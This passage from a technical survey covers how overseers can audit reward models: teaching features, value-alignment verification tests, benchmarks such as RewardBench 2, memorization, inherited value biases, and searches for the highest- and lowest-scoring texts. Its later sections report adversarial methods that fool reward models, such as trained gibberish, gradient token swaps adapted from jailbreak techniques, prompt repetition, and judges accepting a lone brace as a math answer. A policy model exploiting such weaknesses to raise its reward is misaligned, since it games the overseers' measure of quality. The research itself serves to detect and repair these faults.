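Their remedy is to teach features before behavior, starting with the feature that lowers the risk most. In the example above, telling the overseer about quotations would reduce the risk to zero. Peng and colleagues provide some evidence that naming features speeds up learning, although in their experiments a person teaches a machine. They asked the person which of two mushrooms or flights they preferred and which features had mattered, then treated any feature the person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. The machine learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than with preferences alone.

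Both approaches depend on a teacher who knows the relevant features. Haug and colleagues' calculation also requires those features' true weights. Nobody has this information for a text reward model. An incomplete list could also do harm. If it left out quotations, an overseer who reasons like the program in the mushroom study would conclude that quotations don't matter.

### Why the number of features matters

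Now suppose the overseer does know every feature. If the reward model prefers response A to response B, its weights θ must satisfy

θ · (φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0,

where φ lists the features of a response. This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in half along a flat boundary and keeps one side, a half-space. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same description for several kinds of feedback that a person might give a machine. The weights that survive all the cuts form a cone, because doubling every weight changes no preference.

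With k features, fewer than k independent comparisons always leave some direction v that is perpendicular to every difference φ(A) − φ(B). The overseer can add any positive or negative multiple of v to the weights without changing any predicted preference in the examples, so the surviving cone contains an entire line. The cone becomes pointed, meaning that it contains no line, only after at least k independent comparisons.

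In the quotation example, the two differences are (−1, 1, 2) and (−1, 1, 0.5), and the direction perpendicular to both is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting 2 × (1, 1, 0) from the true weights, (1, 2, 0), gives (−1, 0, 0), the weights of a reward model that penalizes accuracy and ignores quotations. This model would have made the same two choices, so even an overseer who knows about quotations can't yet tell whether accuracy raises or lowers the score.

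A third comparison, in which the model prefers (1, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 2), shows that accuracy doesn't lower the score and makes the cone pointed. The cone still contains many wrong weights, such as (0.1, 0, 1), which reward length almost exclusively but are consistent with all three choices. So k comparisons are a minimum, and estimating the weights to a useful precision takes more.

The car had only five features. A reward model whose final layer outputs 4,096 numbers, a common size, would require at least 4,096 comparisons, even if the overseer could understand all of them.

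The count rises further if features interact, for example if a quotation raises the score only when the answer is also accurate. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) calculates how many examples an ideal teacher needs to convey a yes-or-no classifier exactly. If the classifier uses a weighted sum of d features, the number grows in proportion to d. If it uses products of m features at a time, the number grows like the binomial coefficient C(d + m − 1, m). With 20 features, that coefficient is 210 for pairs and 1,540 for triples. For a more flexible classifier based on a Gaussian kernel, no finite number of examples is enough, and the teacher can only convey it approximately.

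A short list of candidates avoids these large numbers, which is why the method looked so efficient on the highway. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a threshold between 0 and 1. If the learner knows that the threshold lies on a grid, two examples, one on each side of it, are enough to identify it, however fine the grid. If the threshold could be anywhere, a learner who keeps every possibility that fits can never identify it from finitely many examples. Listing candidates makes learning faster by assuming that the truth is on the list, and the quotation example shows what happens when it isn't.

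Showing the best possible behavior can also take fewer examples than showing comparisons, because a best behavior beats every alternative and so rules out many possible rewards at once. When Larian and colleagues gave a simulated learner five pieces of feedback of one kind, demonstrations left the least uncertainty about the reward. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did better, because they also rank behaviors that nobody would demonstrate. Larian and colleagues also prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, so their program picks environments before it picks feedback within them. The same should apply to prompts, because no number of comparisons between poems will show whether a reward model scores working code higher than broken code.

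### Best responses, distances and kinds of response

The robot method needs the best trajectory under the true objective and every candidate. A planning program can find good approximations for a car. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in, there are 10^1000 possible responses of 200 tokens, and a neural network's scores have no simple structure that would let a program search all these responses. A trained policy writes high-scoring responses, but they also reflect its starting model and the penalty for drifting from it. Showing them as the reward model's favorites would confuse the reward model's preferences with these other influences.

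This premise is probably the easiest to give up. An auditor can show two responses and which one scored higher, without having to find the best response. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives the probability of that result under any candidate objective that can score both texts. However, each comparison adds only one constraint on the objective, so the overseer needs more examples.

Distance is harder to replace because it has no obvious equivalent for texts. The observer model that worked best on the highway measured how far apart two cars were on the road, which people can see. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one word, while two careful paraphrases may share almost no words. The reward-based distance would still work for text because it needs only scores. However, it did worst of the three that Huang and colleagues tested on people, though the differences were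 not statistically significant.

An auditor could try to learn a distance between texts by asking people whether text A is more like text B or text C. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, calculated how many such answers it takes to recover a distance that weighs p properties and their interactions. In the worst case, it takes p(p + 1)/2 − 1. Twenty properties would require 209 answers, which is feasible if people answer consistently. A dictionary of 4,096 entries, taken from a language model that plays chess, would require about 8.4 million. A shortcut that exploits regularities in the dictionary reduces this to 134,912, which is still far too many for a person to answer.

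Coverage also becomes a matter of degree. An auditor might sort responses into kinds such as refusals, direct answers and requests for clarification, but the same label can mean different things on different topics. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, found that in programming conversations, conciseness meant short code as well as short answers. They sorted conversations into 21 topics, and even four kinds of response for each would make 84 combinations, several times what an overseer can read carefully in one sitting. Gaps matter because overseers who see a reward model favor a refusal on one topic may expect it to do so on every topic, much as people did with the car's merges.

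### Asking a language model for the missing features

An overseer who hasn't thought of quotations could ask a language model what else might explain the scores. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do this in *RewardExplainer*. The explainer reads a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response, and proposes features that might account for the difference. Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The proposal passes if adding the feature raises the reward model's score and removing it lowers the score. The researchers trained the explainer to prefer proposals that passed.

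On response pairs it hadn't seen, 38 to 48 percent of the trained explainer's proposals passed in both directions, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The rate was 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without this training, and 19 to 23 percent for an older method that picks from a fixed list of attributes. A failure doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant, since the rewriting may have changed something else that matters. But more than half the proposals failed, so an auditor shouldn't accept a plausible explanation without testing it.

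In 82 to 92 percent of cases, the trained explainer's proposals also predicted which response the reward model had preferred, but they passed the editing test far less often. In the quotation example, length predicted both of the reward model's choices, but lengthening the response (1, 0, 2) to (1, 0, 6) would leave its score at 1. An overseer who judged explanations by prediction alone would keep length even though it fails the editing test.

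Some of the proposals were useful. From 50 response pairs, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences in one reward model, including favoring padding, formal wording and precise-sounding statements of confidence. They then fine-tuned the model on examples in which the worse response had these properties. Its score on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2 to 78.7 percent. Fine-tuning on an equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2 percent, so the diagnoses accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

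Proposed features partly make up for the overseer's limited imagination, and editing can weed out the false ones, but the list may still be incomplete. The explainer works only from the pairs it is given, so it can't identify a feature that never varies in them. For example, the pairs would almost never include the lone "{" that some judges of math answers accepted as a solution, because ordinary responses don't look like that. A language model may also tend to propose reasons that people commonly give, and miss a dependence that makes no sense to a person.

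The list of dimensions might at least be short enough to manage. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that 21 categories covered more than 89 percent of the reasons a language model extracted from human choices between responses. But these are reasons why people might have preferred a response, and a reward model trained on the same choices may have learned to reward something that merely accompanied them. For example, if people preferred well-supported answers and those answers often contained quotations, the model could have learned to reward quotations.

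### Looking for a single unwanted dependence

An overseer rarely needs to know the whole objective. To decide that a reward model is unfit for use, it may be enough to know that quotations raise the score whether or not they help. Comparing (1, 1, 2), which scores 3, with (1, 0, 2), which scores 1, shows this. The responses differ only in quotations, so this one comparison reveals the sign of the weight on quotations, however many other features there are. The overseer also doesn't need to find a best response or list every candidate.

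This avoids the dimension problem for any one feature, but somebody has to suspect that feature first. The robot method was designed to convey an objective that is already known. An auditor looking for an unwanted dependence doesn't know what it is, so they have to find it before they can choose examples to teach it. Those examples could then help an overseer understand the finding, for instance by showing that the bonus for a quotation is large enough to outweigh an error. But finding one fault doesn't rule out others, and a single pair can't show whether the bonus applies to other prompts, so the auditor still has to choose where to look.

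### A language model in place of the observer model

The remaining proposal is to replace the formal model of the overseer with a language model. An auditor would show it different sets of examples of the reward model's choices, ask it to predict the choices on other pairs, and keep the set that leads to the best predictions. The auditor would not need to specify candidate objectives, weights or a formula for the distance between texts, because the language model supplies its own judgments of which texts are alike and which explanations are plausible. The auditor could also simulate thousands of readings for little money.

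Some evidence suggests that such simulations resemble people. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), language models standing in for the participants of an earlier user study reproduced 6 of its 9 statistical outcomes. They were better at ranking explanations than at matching people's absolute answers, and had trouble with questions about confidence. An auditor choosing between sets of examples mainly needs the ranking. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that a model's explanations helped both people and language models predict its answers to related questions. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed those questions and how capable the predicting model was. Both studies tested explanations, so they support the idea only indirectly.

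A simulator can also predict well without using the examples or explanations it is given. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested language models on predicting another model's classifications with the help of explanations. On film reviews, their predictions matched the correct label nearly 100 percent of the time with every type of prompt, including one with no examples or explanations. They apparently classified the reviews themselves instead of working out what the other model would do. Explicitly telling them to simulate the other model generally lowered their agreement with it.

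The danger is greater with reward models, which usually score the better response higher. A simulator that always picks the better response will look accurate but be wrong in exactly the cases that interest an auditor. In the quotation example, the simulator might be given both comparisons and still predict that the accurate answer will win the next one. The auditor could reduce this problem by scoring the simulator only on pairs that it predicted wrongly before it was given any examples. If a set of examples corrects those predictions, it has given the simulator information about the reward model.

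A language model that simulates a human overseer can read hundreds of comparisons at once and may pick up regularities that no person would notice, so the best examples for it could be useless to the overseer. The single clip that Huang and colleagues chose for an exact observer had the same weakness. An auditor can use a simulator to narrow down the possible sets of examples with little effort, but would still have to test the remaining sets on people.

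## Testing a reward model with chosen comparisons

The methods described so far are meant to teach an overseer a system's objective, but an overseer who only has to decide whether to use the system may not need to know it. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) proposed something like a driving test for robots in *Value Alignment Verification*, in which a person asks the robot a few well-chosen questions and passes or fails it on the answers.

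Testing differs from machine teaching, in which a teacher shows examples with the right answers. A tester shows examples without the answers and checks whether the replies are right. The tester derives the questions from what the person wants, so one test works for every robot. Because the tester needs a description of the person's objective, not the reward model's, testing avoids the circularity that kept the robot method from working on text.

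### How a short test can prove alignment

Brown and colleagues call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the person's reward function from every starting point. This is less demanding than having the same reward function. For example, suppose the person wants the merging car to have w = 0.4, and the two merges in the earlier table are the only situations where the car has a choice. The person then wants the car to go ahead in the first merge and behind in the second. A car goes ahead in the first if its w is below 5/11 (about 0.45) and behind in the second if its w is above 2/9 (about 0.22), so any car with w between those values drives exactly as the person wants. A tester can check this with two questions, without finding out the car's exact w.

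To generalize this, Brown and colleagues start from an older idea, the consistent reward set of a policy π:

CRS(π) = all reward functions under which π is optimal.

For the policy the person wants, this set contains every w from 2/9 to 5/11, including both endpoints. At 5/11, going ahead and going behind earn the same reward in the first merge, so the car might do either. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it belongs to every consistent reward set, yet a robot with that reward could do anything. Membership in the set is therefore necessary for alignment but not sufficient.

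The aligned reward set leaves out such cases. If OPT(R) is the set of all policies that are optimal under R, then

ARS(R) = all reward functions R′ for which OPT(R′) lies inside OPT(R).

Whatever a robot with such a reward does to maximize it will also be optimal for the person. When rewards are weighted sums of features, a robot with weights w′ is sure to be in this set if

w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

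for every state s, every action a that is best for the person and every action b that isn't. Here Φ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the robot would collect by taking action a and then following the person's best policy, with later amounts counting for less. Each inequality is a half-space cut like those in the previous section, except that ties now fail. Many of the cuts follow from others, and a standard optimization method removes the redundant ones, which keeps the test short.

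Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can efficiently verify exact alignment with any of four kinds of question. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, which takes one question, or for the rewards of individual states, which takes at most k questions, where k is the number of features. The tester can also ask how much reward the robot expects from different states and actions, or which of two trajectories it prefers.

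The theorem has two main conditions. The robot must be rational, meaning that it takes only actions that maximize its own reward, and its reward must be a weighted sum of features it shares with the human. Rationality lets the tester draw conclusions about situations outside the test. Without it, watching a robot's actions can't prove anything, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time someone is watching.

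A second theorem shows that two specially built test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and rewards. But the tester has to obtain the robot's complete policy in both, so each of the two queries is very large.

### From gridworlds to driving

In one simulated grid, a robot gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point for each step on land and 50 for each step in water. Two comparisons between paths are enough to verify any rational robot. One checks that it prefers reaching the goal to walking further, and the other checks that it prefers walking on land to entering the water.

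Brown and colleagues also generated misaligned robots in random grids of different sizes. Tests made of path comparisons caught all of them, as the theorem guarantees. When the tester could ask only what the robot would do in a given state, the researchers had to use shortcuts. One was to pick the states where the person's values made the choice of action most important, but this led to many redundant questions. Another, an algorithm designed to choose examples for machine teaching, also chose good test questions. It needed fewer of them and was almost always right, though it occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

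The driving experiment dropped the assumption that people can write down their reward function. A program asked a simulated person to compare pairs of drives, estimated the person's reward function from the answers, and kept the most useful comparisons as a test. The best tests were 100 percent accurate, and one had only six questions. But the researchers counted a reward function as aligned if it agreed with the simulated person on a much larger pool of comparisons produced in the same way. So the tests were good at predicting answers to more questions of the same kind, which is a weaker result than predicting safe driving.

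In a pilot with the researchers' own preferences, accuracy peaked at 72 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The researchers decided which reward functions were truly aligned by looking at a drive that each one produced, and they acknowledge that this procedure isn't justified.

### What the theorem loses when the answers are texts

A reward model is in some ways easier to test than a robot. Anyone with access can read its scores, the same text normally gets the same score, and the model always ranks texts by its own scores. But the condition about features is hard to meet. Brown and colleagues point out that a neural network can supply the features, but the person's values would also have to be a weighted sum of them, and nobody can say how much they care about each of thousands of unlabeled numbers. The auditor could estimate those weights from people's choices, but that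 means training a second reward model to judge the first, and the second could go wrong in the same ways.

Researchers therefore test reward models for text with a benchmark, a collection of comparisons on which people can agree about the right answer, rather than with questions derived from a reward function. They report how often the reward model answers correctly. In Brown and colleagues' theorem, passing the test implies correct behavior everywhere in the environment. A benchmark score is a statistical estimate of accuracy on similar comparisons and implies nothing about prompts of a different kind. It also doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or share a pattern that a policy could exploit. That question doesn't arise in the theorem, because a single wrong answer means failure.

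### How RewardBench 2 chooses its questions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70 percent are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, which makes it less likely that a reward model was trained on them. In five domains, each prompt comes with one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25 percent. The table shows how the researchers established the right answer and how the top model in their ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored.

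| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Leading model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models separately judge it accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | It agrees with a majority vote, and a person has checked it | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It complies or refuses as a rubric requires, and a person has checked it | 96.7 |
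| Focus | 495 | It answers the real prompt, while the others answer altered versions | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several equally good answers | 81.2 |

The ties domain has prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that strongly preferred "red" to "green" would lose points, because both answers are right. Ordinary comparisons can't detect such arbitrary preferences.

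These choices make the answers hard to dispute, but they limit what the benchmark covers. Reward models are mostly used on prompts where several responses are acceptable and people disagree about which is best, and Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided such subjective preferences.

### How well the scores predict training

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of the responses they chose. The correlation is strong, but the two tasks are similar, since the benchmark consists mostly of picking the best of four responses.

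For training a policy, however, Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model's good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient. They trained the same policy with each of 17 reward models, starting from an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy to roughly 60. Some high-scoring reward models did much worse because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used to train the policy.

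Other groups have found the same weakness. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse training results. In the *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) experiments, a reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more than its benchmark score. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges with similar benchmark accuracy. The policy trained with one judge kept improving, while the policy trained with the other collapsed even though its reward rose steadily.

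Part of the explanation may be that accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and a few even help. Measures that take this into account usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better, but the correlation could still be weak. Brown and colleagues had a related problem with their driving tests. When they added randomly generated comparisons, many of them between two bad drives, almost no reward function passed, because the test now required correct rankings of options a good driver would never choose.

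### Where the leading models stand

Reward models now do very well on some benchmarks. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and resistance to being swayed by style, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an average of 96.0 percent for a version of the Skywork model trained on 40 million comparisons. An earlier Skywork model of the same size scored 64.7. A 2025 blog post, *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, raised the question of whether reward modeling was essentially solved. Scores on RewardBench 2 are lower. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the Skywork model at 84.1, the score Malik and colleagues reported, and a scalar reward model with almost nine times as many parameters at 76.5.

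These scores don't carry over to judging what individual users want. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether reward models can identify the response that suits a particular person. No model scored above 76 percent in any of the three subject areas. The Skywork model scored between 67 and 72 percent, and an older model of similar size scored higher in two of the areas.

A highly ranked reward model can also have biases that nobody intended, such as those Fein and colleagues found in a top-ranked model. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, compared 24 models' scores on the first RewardBench with their results on other tests. The RewardBench scores correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on safety and ethics questions, but did not correlate significantly with avoiding gender stereotypes.

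Average bias scores can also hide the problem, because biases in opposite directions can nearly cancel out. One of the tests offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a sentence. An earlier Skywork model preferred the stereotype in 64 percent of the pairs about gender and 58 percent of those about professions, but the anti-stereotype in 57 percent of those about race and 60 percent of those about religion. Across all pairs, it preferred the stereotype 51 percent of the time, which looks neutral.

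Even two tests of the same bias can give different results. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, the one with almost no gender preference on a test that swaps pronouns had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on the sentence test. Results can also depend on how a prompt is worded. On a set of everyday moral questions, one model's accuracy rose from 39 to 99.6 percent when the prompt included an explicit instruction. An auditor who used only the original wording would have concluded that the model usually preferred the morally wrong answer.

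### Whose opinions a reward model rewards

Some questions have no agreed right answer, so a benchmark can't include them. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on opinion surveys instead. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the answers of different groups of people.

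On one dataset, the models' match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Part of that range may have little to do with opinions, because doubling a model's scores can turn a 73/27 percent split between two answers into 88/12 without changing how it ranks them.

Comparing groups within one model avoids this difficulty, and the pattern was fairly consistent across models. On a set of American surveys, the reward models tended to match the same groups best, with an average correlation of 0.67 between their rankings of groups. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a given group made little difference. Elle collected most of the data in 2024, so newer models may differ. These results can inform an overseer's decision, but a model can't pass or fail until someone decides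 whose opinions it should reflect.

### What reward models memorize

Training data may explain some of the gap between benchmark scores and behavior elsewhere. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of people's choices. For each comparison, they measured how much more often the models trained on it got it right than the models that weren't. A large difference means the model memorized that comparison instead of learning a rule that covers it.

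Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models memorized most on comparisons where people strongly preferred one response. This is nearly the reverse of what one would hope, which is that the models learn rules for the easy cases and memorize the difficult ones. The models also picked up accidental details of how researchers had collected the data. In one dataset, it mattered a great deal which language model had written each response, and in the other, it mattered whether the person choosing had joined in a second round of recruitment. On new comparisons, the models relied too heavily on simple cues, favoring responses that were longer or that complied with the request. They had to memorize the cases where a short answer or a refusal was better.

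These are statistical associations. The main experiments used a model with only a billion parameters, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. If the finding holds for leading models, a reward model could pick the right response in a benchmark by recognizing the style of the language model that wrote it. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on groups of people and language models that are absent from the training data. RewardBench 2 only partly meets this standard. Most of its prompts are new, but its responses come from 20 language models, some of which have probably also supplied training data.

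## Showing the texts a reward model scores highest and lowest

A benchmark can reveal only the kinds of mistake that its designers thought to test for. An auditor can find other kinds by searching for the texts that a reward model scores highest and lowest, and then reading them. The search doesn't require a list of features or candidate objectives, or prior agreement on right answers. For example, an overseer who has never thought about quotations could still notice that all the highest-scoring texts contain one.

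The top matters most because training pushes the policy toward it. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the ideal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model. Training therefore favors each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the starting model's responses to a prompt have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. The top-scoring tenth of those responses will make up 63 percent of what the trained policy writes, and the bottom half less than 1 percent.

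*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to work out which scoring errors harm the policy most. If the reward model ranks the best responses in reverse order, the policy can look acceptable while it stays close to the starting model, but its quality collapses as it moves further away. A policy trained with a reward model that instead ranks the best 10 percent correctly and misgrades everything else still comes close to the best achievable result at a moderate distance from the starting model.

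They also tested the idea with rubrics, which GPT-4.1 refined using differences between two responses to the same prompt. On general prompts, the trained policy beat a comparison model 33.5 percent of the time when the two responses came from a fairly good model, and 36.8 percent when they came from a very good one. GPT-4.1 also judged the results, so the gain may partly reflect its biases.

This argument is about the best responses that a policy is at all likely to write. A search for extreme scores can find texts that score much higher but that no policy would produce unprompted, and these can look very different from the policy's best responses.

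### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues found the exact highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a question by limiting each answer to a single token. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. The vocabularies included word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code, and had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters, and nine of them were in the top twenty of the RewardBench ranking in January 2025.

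Two models from the same developer gave quite different lists. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that every passerby has a life as complex as one's own). The one built on Llama put "freedom" first, and also scored "life", "connection" and "opportunity" highly. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for rape and murder, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues see this as a sign that training for harmlessness had a stronger effect on the Gemma-based model, and training for helpfulness on the Llama-based one.

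Both models also gave some of their lowest scores to names for groups of people, such as "blacks" and "homosexuals". A low score alone proves little, because neither word is a sensible answer to the question. But the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below almost every fragment of code, even though those aren't sensible answers either. This is probably because such names appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of harmlessness data. The researchers couldn't confirm this, because developers document their training data poorly.

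The comparison with people used data from a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. The data included 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users on about 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar question. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two models. Ignoring ties, a model therefore put two items in the same order as people about 65 percent of the time, and in the same order as another model about 78 percent of the time.

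The website's users are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models didn't, so some of their disagreement with the models is harmless. The models tended to rank feelings, such as unconditional love, above things like the universe, which people ranked first. The disagreement over the phrase "Black people" is harder to excuse. People ranked it around 200th, but it came around 6,600th in the models' average ranking.

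Asking for the "best" thing instead of the "greatest" barely changed the scores. When the question asked for the "worst" thing, negative words scored well, as they should, but the order did not simply reverse. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few evasive answers, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. An auditor who saw only the answers to "greatest" would miss that the model tends to score noncommittal replies well.

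The models also tended to give common words higher scores. For the "greatest" question, eight of the ten models did this. Common words tend to be more positive, and when the researchers controlled for that, the number fell to five. For the "worst" question, the same correction raised it from seven to eight. A reward model is supposed to measure quality, not familiarity, so the effect seems to be left over from the underlying language model.

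### Tracing "love" and "freedom" to the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on that suspicion in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by testing the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They compared two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships with others.

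When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized by the usual statistical standard. It also appeared in the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included an average of 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models and none for the Gemma-based ones.

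The difference existed before anyone trained these networks as reward models. When the researchers put the same questions to the ordinary language models, Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words. They then asked whether this was one of the largest differences between the two models. The formula for the ideal policy implies that the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts like a reward that would turn one model into the other. An auditor can therefore look for the largest differences by ranking the whole vocabulary by this ratio and reading the words at the top and bottom.

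At first the extremes were junk. A token with a probability of one in a billion under one model and one in a million under the other has a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. A word with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5 has a log ratio of only 1.6. To fix this, the researchers weighted the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

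The common word now scores 0.48, and the rare token scores less than 0.00001. By this measure, the token "Freedom" most distinguished Llama from Gemma. At the other end of the ranking, a formatting mark came first and "Love" second.

They also trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On a different dataset, about 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Another developer's pair of models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. But that developer's training method was meant to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may have preserved the base model's biases too.

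The researchers got their first hint from the top-scoring words, which were "love" for one model and "freedom" for the other. They were convinced by the median ranks of whole groups of words over many prompts. They couldn't have told a lasting preference from an accident of one question by looking only at the top-scoring word.

### Searching through longer responses

With 256,000 tokens there are already 65 billion possible two-token answers, so for longer responses an auditor has to search without scoring everything.

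Christian and colleagues adapted a method for getting around the safety training of chatbots. It starts with an arbitrary string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the network's gradients to estimate which swaps will change the score most. On the small Gemma-based model, "LOVE" had scored 4.6 as a single token, but the search found that it scored 9.0 between the marks for bold type, which suggests that the model rewards formatting. Among longer answers about the best thing ever, one of the highest-scoring strings ended with "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which has the right mood but isn't natural English.

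A more powerful search can find high-scoring texts that don't even convey a mood. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce meaningless strings that would score highly. Their main target was the Skywork model that leads RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5, and gave the gibberish from the two versions of the attack 33.6 and 43.8. In the stronger version, all 800 strings outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens scored −3.4, so the reward model doesn't score gibberish highly in general. The search had found particular patterns to which the network responds very strongly, and reading the strings won't reveal why.

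Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for responses whose high scores were likely to be mistakes. They trained a policy to write responses that the target reward model scored above average, and subtracted several times a second reward model's score from the policy's reward. If two reward models both track quality but make different errors, this favors responses that only the target overrates. The researchers counted an attack as successful when the target preferred the policy's response to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they trained another policy on the target's score alone for three times as long as was beneficial.

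| Target | Search, human judges | Search, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Search, Llama 405B as judge | Overlong ordinary training, human judges | What the search exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 100 | 99 | 99 | 20 | Repeating the prompt could score highly |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83 | 71 | 24 | 24 | Nonsense in the middle of a long text could go unpunished |
| Nemotron 340B | 79 | 76 | 82 | 18 | Text without punctuation could score highly |

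The human figures come from four people who judged 50 pairs for each method. The much lower figure from one of the language-model judges may mean that the responses fooled the judge as well.

Each reward model had its own weakness, and responses that exploited it mostly failed on the other models, so an auditor can't reuse extreme texts collected from a different model. The search found real faults, but mostly not the ones that ordinary training had begun to exploit. Even after far too much training, ordinary policies often wrote good responses with small quirks, such as excessive formatting.

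The faults could be repaired. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model. After two rounds of this, their search no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before their quality declined. The repaired model may still have had faults, because the search misses any mistake that both reward models share, and a different search might have found more.

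An auditor may care just as much about good responses with low scores, because training will teach the policy to avoid them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, searched for both these and bad responses with high scores. For the good responses, they generated text from a policy trained to write good ones. At each step, they considered its five most likely next tokens and chose one mainly for how much it would lower the score, but also for how natural it was. For the bad responses, they used a policy trained to write bad ones and favored tokens that would raise the score.

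In one example, a refusal to help with a cyberattack on a bank scored −1.2, while two responses that complied scored 3.3 and 2.1. The refusal was full of random capitals and misspellings, which justified a somewhat lower score, but not one below both of the others. By contrast, a misspelled and partly nonsensical answer about stealing personal data scored 6.0, nearly twice as high as the response that people had preferred.

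This search found good responses with low scores more effectively than random edits or asking a language model to vary chosen attributes. The simpler methods also worked for finding bad responses with high scores. Letting the search choose among ten tokens instead of five uncovered more of these, but made the text harder to read. The reward models tested were fairly weak, agreeing with people on only 63 and 69 percent of test comparisons, so their mistakes may have been easier to find than those of a leading model. Pathmanathan and Huang point out that their method finds failures but doesn't explain them.

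### How much a high score implies about quality

Suppose a text's score is the sum of its true value V and an error E. If both are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0, the expected value of a text with score s is

s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

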